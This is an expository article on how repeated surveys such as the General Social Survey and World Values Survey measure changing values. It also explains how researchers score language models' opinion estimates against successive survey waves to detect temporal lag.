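# Measured Changes in Human Values and Whether Language Models Keep Up

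## How surveys measure changing values and how training ties a model to the past

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text. People ask such models for advice, summaries of public opinion and help with decisions, so it matters what the models have learned about human values. They learn this from writing and from human judgments that developers collect before releasing them, but values change over time. Over the past fifty years, opinion on race, sex, religion and the family has shifted a long way in many countries, and surveys that repeat the same questions have measured the change in percentage points. Researchers can therefore compare a model with successive rounds of a survey to see which year it most resembles and whether newer data bring it up to date.

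Much of the evidence comes from two long-running surveys, the General Social Survey in the United States and the international World Values Survey.

### The two surveys

The General Social Survey (GSS) began in 1972. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, carries out the fieldwork. *Overview* (Marsden and Smith, 2016) describes the GSS as a repeated cross-sectional survey, meaning that it puts the same questions to a new random sample of the population in each round, or wave. NORC fielded the survey almost every year until 1993 and every second year from 1994. The pandemic disrupted this schedule, and the latest waves date from 2021, 2022 and 2024. The survey covers adults living in households, which leaves out people in prisons, nursing homes and student dormitories. Its repeated core includes questions about abortion, free speech, confidence in institutions, crime,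 gender roles, race relations, government spending, religion, sexual morality and happiness. To fit so many questions into one interview, NORC usually puts each attitude question to a random two thirds of the respondents.

NORC completed 3,309 interviews in its main sample for the 2024 wave, a response rate of 44.6%. Before 2000, the rate was around 75 to 77%. A low response rate leaves more room for distortion if the people who decline hold different views from those who take part, though it does not distort a result by itself.

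The World Values Survey started in 1981 and has since reached almost 120 societies, by its own count. National teams interview representative samples with a standard questionnaire on family, religion, tolerance, politics, trust and well-being. Samples are smaller than in the GSS. For the fifth wave, the International Household Survey Network's catalogue gives a minimum of 1,200 completed interviews in most countries. The seven finished waves run from 1981–1984 to 2017–2022, with gaps of several years between some of them, and the list of countries changes from wave to wave. The dates are also approximate. The seventh wave closed only in April 2024, according to the European Values Study, a sister project, and the wave's final update included interviews held in India in 2023.

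The World Values Survey's eighth wave is in progress. Fieldwork opened in Canada and Thailand in early 2024, with a target of more than 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025), but in April 2026 the survey still listed data for only the first seven waves. The European part of the wave runs later than the rest, and a joint file will cover 2024 to 2028, under the European Values Study's *Cooperation agreement* (2023) with the World Values Survey Association. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025), a page last updated in October 2026, lists several European countries as in the field and many more as due to start in 2026 and 2027. For most countries, the newest public wave is already several years old, so a model that matches it perfectly may still be behind the population.

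### When a shift is real

Every sample differs a little from the population by chance, so two waves will rarely give identical figures even if nobody's opinion has moved. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are. Suppose support for some policy goes from 50% in one wave to 54% in the next, with 1,500 respondents each time. For two independent samples drawn completely at random, the standard error of the difference is

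√(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,500 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The shift of 4 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which makes it significant at the 95% level. By convention, the threshold for that level is 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce a wider gap less than one time in twenty.

However, it passes only if we assume a simple random sample, which the GSS does not use. Sending interviewers to 1,500 scattered addresses would cost too much, so NORC first selects areas, then smaller areas within them, then households. Neighbours tend to resemble one another in income, religion and politics, so a second interview on the same block adds less information than one elsewhere. *Calculating Design-Corrected Standard Errors for the General Social Survey, 1975-2012* (Pedlow, 2013) explains that software that ignores this clustering understates the standard errors.

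The design effect expresses the loss. It is the ratio between the variance of an estimate under the actual design and its variance under simple random sampling, so the standard error grows by its square root. Stanford University's *General Social Surveys (GSS)* puts the figure for the GSS between 1.5 and 1.8. An appendix to the GSS codebook from NORC makes the same point in another way: an early sample of 1,500 was about as informative as 1,000 people chosen completely at random. The example then looks like this:

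| Design effect | Standard error of the difference | Shift in standard errors | 95% interval for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8 points | 2.2 | 0.4 to 7.6 points |
| 1.5 | 2.2 points | 1.8 | −0.4 to 8.4 points |
| 1.8 | 2.4 points | 1.6 | −0.8 to 8.8 points |

With a design effect of 1.5, the shift is no longer significant. The data are compatible with both no change and a rise of 8 points, so they don't show that opinion stayed the same. Two waves with samples of this size can reliably establish only shifts of about 4.4 points or more on a question near 50%. Several waves that all move in the same direction are much stronger evidence of a shift than any single pair. Anyone who compares a hundred questions across two waves should expect about five "significant" shifts from chance alone.

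If two neighbouring waves of a survey differ by less than their sampling error, they provide little evidence that a model resembles one rather than the other.

### Changes in the measurement

Some shifts in survey results come from changes in how people were surveyed rather than in what they thought. Until 2018 nearly all GSS respondents talked to an interviewer at home. In 2021 the pandemic forced NORC to collect answers on the web, with telephone interviews as a supplement, and since 2022 the survey has combined web questionnaires with interviews in person. People may report things in a web questionnaire that they would not tell an interviewer, and they respond differently to a list of answers when they read it than when they hear it. For example, when asked about the ideal number of children, web respondents see "as many as you want" among the options, while interviewers record that answer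 only if someone volunteers it.

NORC built an experiment into the 2022 wave to test how much the order of contact methods matters. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes two randomly assigned groups of households. One group received a web invitation first, and interviewers later visited a subsample of those who had not replied. The other group received the interviewer's visit first and the web invitation later. Among answers collected by the first method alone, 30% of the 614 answer categories differed significantly between the groups, some by more than ten points. After the follow-up answers were added, under 4% differed significantly, and 83% of the differences were within three points.

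That is reassuring about the current design but less so about the long trend, because neither group reproduced the old survey. Even in the group where the interviewer came first, 28% of respondents answered on the web. NORC's *What's New in 2024* therefore asks analysts to warn readers that changes seen in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may reflect shifts in opinion, method or both.

The risk varies by question. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* classifies 23 of 163 items as likely to be sensitive to survey method, including church attendance and confidence in Congress, education and medicine, which web respondents rated lower. Another 21, including abortion for any reason, need further study. Items on the death penalty, gun permits and same-sex relations appear less sensitive. Respondents chose or accepted their survey method, so part of each gap may come from differences between the groups.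 Even so, a model that seems to overstate Americans' trust in medicine could be reproducing a 2018 interview figure while being judged against a 2022 figure based largely on web responses.

The same problem is more acute when a question's wording changes. The GSS rule, as Marsden and Smith quote it, is "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure". When the survey must alter a question, it ideally gives the old wording to one random part of the sample and the new wording to another in the same year, to measure how many percentage points the wording alone shifts the answers. A survey question paraphrased for a model is also a new question, so the model's answer may not be comparable with the published series.

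### Changed minds and new generations

A shift that passes all of these checks can happen because people change their minds or because younger people replace older ones. If half of a population is older, with 40% support, and half is younger, with 60% support, overall support is 50%. If older people amounting to a fifth of the population die and young adults with 60% support replace them, overall support rises to 54%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Overall support would also reach 54% if nobody died and support rose by 4 points in each group.

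The first process is cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in the same period. Because the GSS records age, analysts can follow each cohort across waves even though each wave interviews different people. Allen Downey's *You Would Choose Now* (2026) does this for a question on open housing, which asks people to choose between a law that lets homeowners refuse a buyer because of race and a law that forbids it. In 1973 about 65% chose the first law; by 2024 fewer than 20% did. Cohorts born between 1900 and 1960 differ strongly from each other, while later ones hardly differ. Support for the first law also fell within cohorts, so both processes were at work.

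Such splits require an assumption, because birth year plus age always equals the survey year and the data alone cannot fully separate the effects of all three. They still help in judging how predictable a trend is. Generational replacement depends on births and deaths, so forecasters can predict much of it. Changes in people's minds are harder to predict because they can follow an event and later reverse.

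### Different speeds and directions

The long decline on open housing took place in one country, and trends across countries are less uniform. World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2022, for 76 countries with at least two waves, show national averages moving apart on 27 of 40 value questions, most sharply on tolerance and personal freedom. The divergence has slowed, but it also appears within a fixed set of 33 countries between the 1990s and the 2010s, so the changing list of participants is unlikely to explain it. Between each country's first and latest waves, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. A model that has learned "people are becoming more permissive" as a general rule would be right about Australia but wrong about Pakistan.

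Different measures of the same attitude can also show different trends. Benedek Kurdi, Tessa Charlesworth and their colleagues, in *International stability and change in explicit and implicit attitudes* (2025), used answers that 1.4 million people in 33 countries gave on the Project Implicit websites between 2009 and 2019. Explicit attitudes are what people report about themselves. The sites measure implicit attitudes with a sorting task, in which someone who pairs "thin" with "good" faster than "fat" with "good" scores as biased against fat people. Explicit bias fell on all five topics, from 18% for body weight to 43% for sexuality. Implicit bias fell 36% on sexuality and stayed level on race, age and body weight. Implicit bias on skin tone fell and then rose, ending 20% higher.

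The percentages are relative changes in a bias score, not changes in the share of people who are biased. The participants were volunteers who found a website, and according to *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (Yates, 2025), most of the countries are in the northern hemisphere. The contrast between the two measures is harder to dismiss, since the same sites supplied both. Norms about what people can say may have changed faster than their underlying associations.

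Trends can also reverse. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, a working paper, report that bias among American volunteers on the same platform rose between 2021 and 2024 on all seven topics they examined, after declining for more than a decade. Their earlier statistical models had projected further decline or, for some implicit measures, stability. Young respondents, who had previously moved fastest towards neutrality, now showed larger increases than older ones. Explicit bias scores for sexuality, transgender people, race and skin tone rose by 10 to 108%. The highest percentages can mislead, because explicit race bias had reached neutrality in 2020 and even a small change from a base near zero is a large percentage. The sample leans female, liberal and college-educated, and although the researchers weighted it to keep its make-up constant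 over time, weighting does not make volunteers a random sample. The finding is still a serious warning for any method that updates a model by extending the last known trend, because a reversal like this would leave the model confidently wrong.

### Where a model's picture of values comes from

Developers usually build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model is trained on a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and code. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually followed more probable. This procedure does not favour recent text, so a newspaper column from 1998 counts as much as a forum post from last month unless the developers weight them differently. Many documents also carry no reliable date.

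A simplified calculation shows how this could produce a lag. Suppose a third of the text on some issue dates from 2004, a third from 2014 and a third from 2024, and that the share of approving statements was 40%, 50% and 60% in those years. A model that reproduced the mixture would approve 50% of the time, which matches the 2014 level and is ten years behind. If the shares were instead 50%, 60% and 50%, the model would approve 53% of the time and look more approving than the 2024 population. Real models don't simply average, because they also respond to cues in the prompt, including dates, and the people who write online have never been a random sample of the public. Old text can still pull a model away from the present figure, in a direction that depends on how approval changed over time.

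The training cutoff is the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. People keep writing about a period long after it ends, so the training text may include only a small part of what is eventually written about the last months before the cutoff. Surveys add a further delay because their results appear months or years after the interviews. A model's information also becomes more dated while the model is in use, because the cutoff does not change. A model with web search can look up newer figures, but only if it searches, and most questions that involve a value judgment do not seem to need a search.

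Post-training refers to the later stages of training, in which example answers and judgments shape how the model responds. Typically, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. These judgments also reflect the time when they were made. Raters working this year under current guidelines can pull a model towards current norms even if most of its pretraining text is old. Reused comparisons from years ago pull it towards older norms, and an automated judge trained on older text may do the same. Raters and the people who write their guidelines are also not a representative sample of the public, so a model can come out of post-training ahead of average opinion, or different from it in other ways, without simply being out of date.

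### Three things a test may measure

Because the training stages affect a model in different ways, asking whether it knows current values involves at least three questions. The first is what view the model expresses as its own. A tester asks it a survey question directly and records its answer or the probability it gives to each option. Those probabilities form an opinion distribution that can be compared with the survey's. The second is how the model estimates a population's views. Asked how Americans would divide on the question, it states percentages, which form a verbalized distribution. The third is how the model behaves in a task that involves the value without naming it.

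A model's expressed view can be current while its estimate of public opinion and its conduct are outdated. In a hypothetical but realistic example, again about open housing, a model says it would vote for the law that forbids a seller to refuse a buyer because of race, the choice of more than 80% of Americans in 2024. It estimates that 35% of Americans would choose the other law, though the GSS share fell below that level years ago. When asked to help a seller choose between two equal offers, it recommends the family who will "fit in with the neighbours", an idea common in older writing about property.

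The split arises because developers put much effort into training direct answers about discrimination, have much less reason to correct a poorly recalled statistic, and cannot write example tasks for every situation in which an old assumption can surface. Only the estimate has a clear right answer, which is the result of the latest survey wave, within its margin of error. A survey can show how far the model's expressed view is from the public's, but not that it should be closer. Behaviour is the hardest to check against either series, because the surveys record what people say they think, and few of their questions show what the same people would do with two offers on a house.

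## Scoring a language model against a survey and its earlier waves

Most comparisons between models and surveys use a method that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They collected 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls and named the collection OpinionQA. For each question, they worked out how Americans divided among the answers, overall and within 60 groups such as Democrats, Catholics and people over 65. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with the answers labelled A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter as the next piece of text. They left out refusals, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, and treated the result as the model's opinion distribution.

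Even the least typical of the 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the models did. Most models were about as far from the public's opinions as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

Training on human feedback made the match worse. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's davinci, which was only pretrained, scored 0.792 against political moderates. The later text-davinci-003, also trained on human feedback, scored 0.705. The score fell for every ideological group, but by 0.111 for very conservative people and only 0.053 for liberals, so part of the drop reflects a political tilt. The rest comes from text-davinci-003 typically putting more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. When the researchers shifted each group's answers toward its most common one in the same way, the model matched liberals and moderates well, so it had reproduced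 their majority view but not the disagreement among them.

Newer models do little better on the same test. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) is one of the few recent works to repeat it. The paper gives GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a score of 0.709 against Democrats and 0.662 against Republicans, which is about the range text-davinci-003 covered across ideological groups.

In other recent work, the effect of post-training depended on what the tester asked for. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models, which have only been pretrained, with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. In one test, the models replied to an interviewer in free text, as members of the public might, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. All three base models came closer to the real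 distributions than their post-trained versions, which kept giving nearly the same reply. In the other test, the models estimated the percentages directly, and the post-trained versions did better in two pairs and about equally well in the third. Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, was the best estimator, with less than half the error of a guess that gives every answer the same share.

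*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found a related trade-off among 45 models on 20 datasets. Post-training on instructions improved a model's predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. This is a problem for measuring a lag, because opinion must pass through near-even division when the majority changes sides.

These results do not show which period a model reflects, because they compare it with only one set of human answers per question. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge that their survey data come from 2019, while the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, and that it is unclear whether the models reflect one period or a blend of several. A tester needs at least two survey waves to find out.

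### From a score to a number of years

The alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues has a simple formula:

alignment = average over all questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

N is the number of ordered answers to a question, and WD is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Moving one respondent to a neighbouring answer counts as one step, and the distance is the smallest average number of steps per respondent needed to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is largest, at N − 1, when every respondent has to move from one end of the scale to the other, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

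The researchers chose this distance because it accounts for the order of the answers. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all". A measure that compares the share of each answer separately would rate both models as equally wrong.

Suppose a survey asks a question with four ordered answers in two waves, twelve years apart:

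| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older wave | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Latest wave | 25% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Model | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% |

For ordered answers, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The running totals are 40, 70 and 90% in the older wave and 30, 60 and 85% for the model. The gaps are 10, 10 and 5 points, so the distance is 0.25 and the score is 1 − 0.25/3 ≈ 0.917. The latest wave has running totals of 25, 55 and 80%, each 5 points from the model's. The distance is 0.15 and the score is 0.95, so the model fits the latest wave better.

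The two waves are 0.40 apart. The model's answer is 0.25 from the older wave, or 62.5% of the way to the newer one. If opinion moved at a steady pace, the model's answer matches the population 7.5 years after the older wave, which gives a temporal lag of about 4.5 years.

The conversion into years works here because the model lies between the waves, so its distances to them (0.25 and 0.15) add up to the distance between the waves (0.40). If they add up to more, part of the mismatch is unrelated to time and the number of years may mean little.

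Sampling error also limits precision. With simple random samples of 1,200 people in each wave, the 95% interval around the 4.5-year estimate extends about 1.3 years either way. If opinion had moved only a quarter as far and the model had covered the same proportion of the change, the interval would extend about 5 years either way. Averaging over many questions helps only if opinion moved on them, because a question with identical results in both waves adds the same amount to both scores.

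A model that scores well on the overall shares may still be wrong about groups within the population. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave four recent models the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 European Union survey on attitudes to AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest error for individual respondents, but other models sometimes came closer to the overall spread of answers. This matters for values that shift as generations replace each other, because a model that matches today's national figure but has the wrong figures for young and old people would predict the next wave poorly.

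### Three ways to obtain a model's distribution

The worked example assumes the model's distribution is known. In practice, testers have to extract it, and their choice of method can change the result more than their choice of model.

The OpinionQA method uses the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, the fragments of text it produces one at a time. It needs only one query per question, but not every company makes these probabilities available. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes another problem, which is that the first token may reveal little about the answer because a model may begin with a phrase such as "My answer is". Repeated sampling avoids this problem by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by asking for a long series of answers at once. The third method, the verbalized distribution, takes only one query.

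Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the three approaches. They first told the model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for "H" and "T" were often far from the stated figure. A series of 30 simulated flips came much closer, as did the percentages the model wrote out.

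They then asked five models to reproduce the answers of particular groups, on political questions, on questions from international surveys and on which books people would like to read. The error in this table is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match:

| How GPT-4 gave its distribution | Average error |
|---|---|
| Verbalized distribution | 0.229 |
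| Series of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |
| For comparison: equal shares for all answers | 0.363 |

Some of the error in the series of answers is unavoidable, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. The token probabilities have no sampling error, but they did worse than a guess that ignores the question, mainly because they were concentrated on one or two answers. The low scores in the original OpinionQA study therefore probably understate what the models had learned about public opinion.

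Asking a model the same question repeatedly has a similar weakness. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) used 84 questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans, divided into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as a member of the group and, separately, estimated the percentage of the group that would give each answer. The direct estimate was closer to the survey results than the repeated answers were in 77.3% of cases. The repeated answers varied far too little, while the spread of the direct estimates was only slightly too wide.

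The methods also measure different things. A verbalized distribution captures a model's estimate of opinion, while the other two methods show which answer it would give. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three models predict the opinion of a particular country. The answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability on 37% of World Values Survey questions. A lag measured with verbalized distributions therefore applies to a model's estimates of opinion and may not apply to its own answers.

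### Answer order and evenly spread answers

A more basic objection is that a model can appear to match a population without having learned anything about it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, a 2024 conference paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and measured the token probabilities of their answers. All the models showed a substantial bias linked to the letter "A". In the paper's illustration, a model is asked whether a person has given birth in the past year. It gives "A" a probability of 0.82 when "A" stands for "yes" and 0.80 when it stands for "no".

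To remove this bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. The base models then gave nearly equal shares to every answer, whatever the question. Instruction-trained models varied more, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of real people. GPT-4 came closest to the census figures, but it was nearer to them than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

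An equal split across the answer options scores well against groups whose members are evenly divided and badly against groups that mostly agree. In the Pew polls, people over 65 have the least even answers of any age group, and widowed people have the least even answers of any marital status. Santurkar and colleagues had found both groups poorly represented. The groups that best matched the base models, including moderates and people on lower incomes, have the most even answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in international survey data. Some of the apparent underrepresentation of older people may therefore reflect how much they agree with one another on surveys.

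Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the answers in different orders and reported that their results held. This is a fair reply to the charge of order bias, but it does not solve the other problem, because reordering the answers does not make a flat distribution more informative.

The same effect can make a model look more current or more outdated than it is. In the worked example, a model that assigns 25% to every answer is 0.10 from the latest wave (a score of 0.967) and 0.50 from the older one (0.833). On the latest wave, it scores higher than the model with the 4.5-year lag, although it contains no information about either wave. It looks current only because the public became more evenly divided. If the public had become less evenly divided, the same answers would look outdated. The check on distances catches this case because 0.10 and 0.50 add up to more than 0.40.

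Verbalized distributions answer about half of the objection, since they are not very sensitive to the order of the answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, shuffled the answers for eight models and found correlations of 0.966 to 0.997 between the alignment scores by country before and after. Sampled answers can be less stable. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale shifted a small model's average answers in every group. The shuffling test is limited, though, because a model that gives every answer an equal share would pass it perfectly.

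The later work by Liu and colleagues is less reassuring about flatness. They measured how evenly a distribution spreads over the answers, from 0 when everything falls on one answer to 1 for an equal split. Across three collections of survey questions, human answers averaged 0.75 and verbalized distributions 0.85, while token probabilities were far too concentrated at 0.32. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match for OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model with almost no Mongolian text in its training data, because Mongolian answers are close to an equal split. Mongolia fell to tenth place when the researchers blended the verbalized distribution with the token probabilities.

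Verbalized distributions carry information, since they beat equal shares in the test by Meister and colleagues. They still score better when a population is evenly divided, so anyone who compares waves should also report how an equal split would score against each one. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods, likewise recommends comparing stated probabilities with baselines that use the same information. Hu and colleagues build such a baseline into their score, where 0 means no better than equal shares and 100 means a perfect match. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero.

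The alignment score has no such baseline, so it can look more impressive than it should. On this scale, the errors that Grief-Albert and colleagues found are equivalent to scores of about 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models, and 0.81 for a guess that gives every answer an equal share. The difference on those questions is only a tenth of the scale.

### Three waves of the World Values Survey

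Liu and colleagues used the alignment score to test which period's opinions models reflect. They took 75 opinion questions that appear in Waves 5, 6 and 7 of the World Values Survey. Including Wave 4 would have cut the number to 48. For each question, each model gave one distribution of answers without being told a country or a year, and the researchers compared it with the real answers from selected countries in each wave. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both scored highest against Wave 7, the latest. Their scores also varied less between countries in that wave. The researchers conclude that models align most closely with contemporary opinion.

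They offer two explanations. First, most of the human feedback in post-training comes from present-day annotators, whose ethical and social views are closer to recent public opinion. Second, mobile internet and social media have produced more accessible data about recent years.

Both explanations are plausible, but the study tests neither. If annotators were the cause, a post-trained model should favour Wave 7 more strongly than its base version does, and the study includes no base models. The prompt also makes the annotator explanation less convincing, because it called for a distribution "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", which is an estimate of other people's views. Annotators can reward a model for expressing views they share, but it is less clear how this would improve its recall of survey percentages. A third possibility is that the models' training text included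 published Wave 7 results.

The choice of countries is a bigger problem. The researchers averaged the human answers across all countries and scored this average against each country. For each model, they then kept only the countries where the model's score was within 0.02 of the average's score. This left six countries and regions for GPT-5 (Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay) and seven for DeepSeek-R1, including Australia, Germany and the United States. The researchers dropped three of the eight models from the comparison because fewer than five countries qualified for each.

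The researchers applied this rule to the Wave 7 data. Most countries failed because the model matched them less well than the average did, so the rule mainly kept countries where the model did comparatively well in the latest wave. For example, two countries might both have a benchmark of 0.90, with the model's score rising from 0.85 in Wave 5 to 0.89 in Wave 7 for one and falling from 0.89 to 0.85 for the other. The rule would keep only the first, so the chart would show a rise although the average over both countries is flat. The rule may also have helped narrow the spread between countries in Wave 7. Repeating the analysis with all countries, or choosing them by their Wave 5 scores, would show how much the result depends on the selection.

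Even without this problem, a model can fit the latest of three waves best and still be many years behind current opinion. If a country was surveyed in 2012 for Wave 6 and in 2018 for Wave 7, and opinion moved steadily between them, any model whose answers reflect opinion from after 2015 will fit Wave 7 better than Wave 6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could therefore have been more than nine years behind and still have fit Wave 7 best.

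The study also shows the scores by wave only in a chart and does not report how much opinion in each country changed between waves, so readers cannot convert the scores into years. That would require a separate calculation for each country, like the one behind the forty-country results in the next section. The study does provide some evidence against the most extreme lag. If GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 still described the opinions of the 2000s, they should have fitted Wave 5 best, at least in the selected countries.

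### Putting real survey answers in the prompt

If a model's estimate is off, the cheapest correction is to supply it with data. Liu and colleagues tested this on 144 questions from Wave 7 in ten countries. Their standard prompt contained five example questions with arbitrary percentages, which served only to show the format. In a second version they also told the model which country to represent, and in a third they replaced the arbitrary percentages with that country's real ones. They ran each version in English and in the country's language. These are the alignment scores for two of the countries:

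| Prompt | China, average of eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average of eight models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Country named, five real distributions | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.898 |
| Same, in the country's language | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.922 |

Naming the country and adding real distributions raised the average score by 0.024 across all ten countries, with gains ranging from 0.010 in Uruguay to 0.048 in China. This is a modest but useful gain on a scale where predicting equal shares for every answer may already score around 0.8. Switching to the local language helped in more than 82% of the 240 comparisons.

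Most of GPT-5's improvement came from the country's name alone. Adding real distributions improved the score by almost nothing for China and lowered it for Germany when the prompt was in English. This is probably because a stronger model has already learned much of what the examples contain, so the prompt mainly has to specify whose opinion the tester wants.

Showing a model real survey distributions can also correct its caricature of a group. When Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats, the models answered "very unlikely" to 13% of the questions about reading a particular book, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Showing the models five real distributions from similar questions reduced the gap considerably.

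Such examples may bring an outdated model's estimates of opinion up to date, or they may only give it more information about the country. The experiment by Liu and colleagues cannot separate these effects because it used no examples from earlier waves. If a country's Wave 5 answers improved the match with Wave 7 just as much, the benefit would have little to do with how recent the data are. The same control would be useful for models fine-tuned on survey answers.

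## Testing models on how values changed in forty countries

Opinion changes at different speeds in different countries, so measuring a model's lag in years means comparing it with each country's own series of surveys. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) did this for four commercial models and 40 countries in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. The models did fairly well on snapshot alignment, which means that a model's estimate of a country's values matches the latest survey. They did poorly on change alignment, which means that a model's estimates for different years move in the same direction as the survey results, by the same amount and at the same time. The headline figures overstate the evidence for a lag in years.

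### The two axes of the map

The study summarises a country's values as a point on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to Inglehart and Welzel (2005) in *Exploring the Unknown*, people in traditional societies emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, and reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Near the survival end, people put economic and physical security first, report lower well-being, trust others less and are less tolerant of groups such as foreigners and gay people. Near the self-expression end, they care more about tolerance, participation and quality of life.

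The two axes come from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions in many correlated answers. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), they account for about 71% of the variance between societies, and the correlation between successive waves is above 0.9. Countries therefore keep much the same positions relative to one another, but the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes a general drift towards secular and self-expression values as populations become richer and better educated.

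Ten survey questions determine a country's position:

| Axis | Questions |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God; whether abortion is justifiable; national pride; whether greater respect for authority would be good; qualities children should learn at home |
| Survival to self-expression | Happiness; trust in other people; whether homosexuality is justifiable; signing petitions; most important goals for the country |

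*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), an earlier comparison, used the same ten questions and followed the survey association's statistical procedure. Daryani and colleagues took a simple average instead, so that they could score survey respondents and models by the same rule. They first put every question on a common scale by subtracting the average answer of all respondents and dividing by the standard deviation. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, for example, the average is 3.58 on a ten-point scale and the standard deviation is 3.21, so a country with an average of 6.79 scores 1 on that question. A country's position on the second axis is the mean of five such scores.

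Because Daryani and colleagues use a simple average, half of a country's position on the first axis depends on a single survey question. The question, which is about children, lets people choose up to five qualities from a list, and four of these count towards the map: independence, determination, religious faith and obedience. The official procedure combines the four into one index, but Daryani and colleagues count each separately, so they make up four of the axis's eight components.

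### Countries, models and prompts

The researchers selected every country that took part in Wave 7 and had at least three surveys between Waves 4 and 7. Fourteen countries had four surveys and 26 had three, for a total of 134 country-waves (one country in one wave). The interviews ran from about 1999 to 2023. The researchers kept countries where some questions were missing, because the gaps are mostly on politically and morally sensitive topics in authoritarian, religious or post-conflict societies, which are among the most interesting cases. As a result, nine countries have less precise positions. Iraq's is based on only eight of the thirteen components.

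The four models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. Newer models have since come out, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Each model answered the questions under three prompts. The first asked about "a population of adults" without naming a country or year. The second named a country, and the third named a country and the year of one of its surveys, as in "adults living in Argentina in 2017". For every question, the researchers averaged ten verbalized distributions, so the results measure the models' estimates of public opinion, not the views they express as their own.

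Apart from the year, the third prompt differs between waves only in the wording of one answer about happiness and in the list of children's qualities, both of which also changed in the survey. If a model's estimates for 2000 and 2018 differ, the year in the prompt is almost certainly the reason.

### Distance from the latest survey

The measure of snapshot alignment is the straight-line distance between a model's point for a country and that country's point in its latest survey. A model that is 0.12 too high on one axis and 0.09 too low on the other has an error of √(0.12² + 0.09²) = 0.15. Most countries lie within 0.7 of the centre on each axis, and the average distance from the centre across all countries is 0.40.

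If a model's estimate is 0.15 too high on the self-expression axis and the error is spread evenly over the five questions, the model overestimates acceptance of homosexuality by about half a point on the ten-point scale and the share of people who trust others by about 7 percentage points.

| Average distance from the latest survey | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
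| No country or year named | 0.532 | 0.493 | 0.550 | 0.616 |
| Country named | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Country and year named | 0.151 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.231 |

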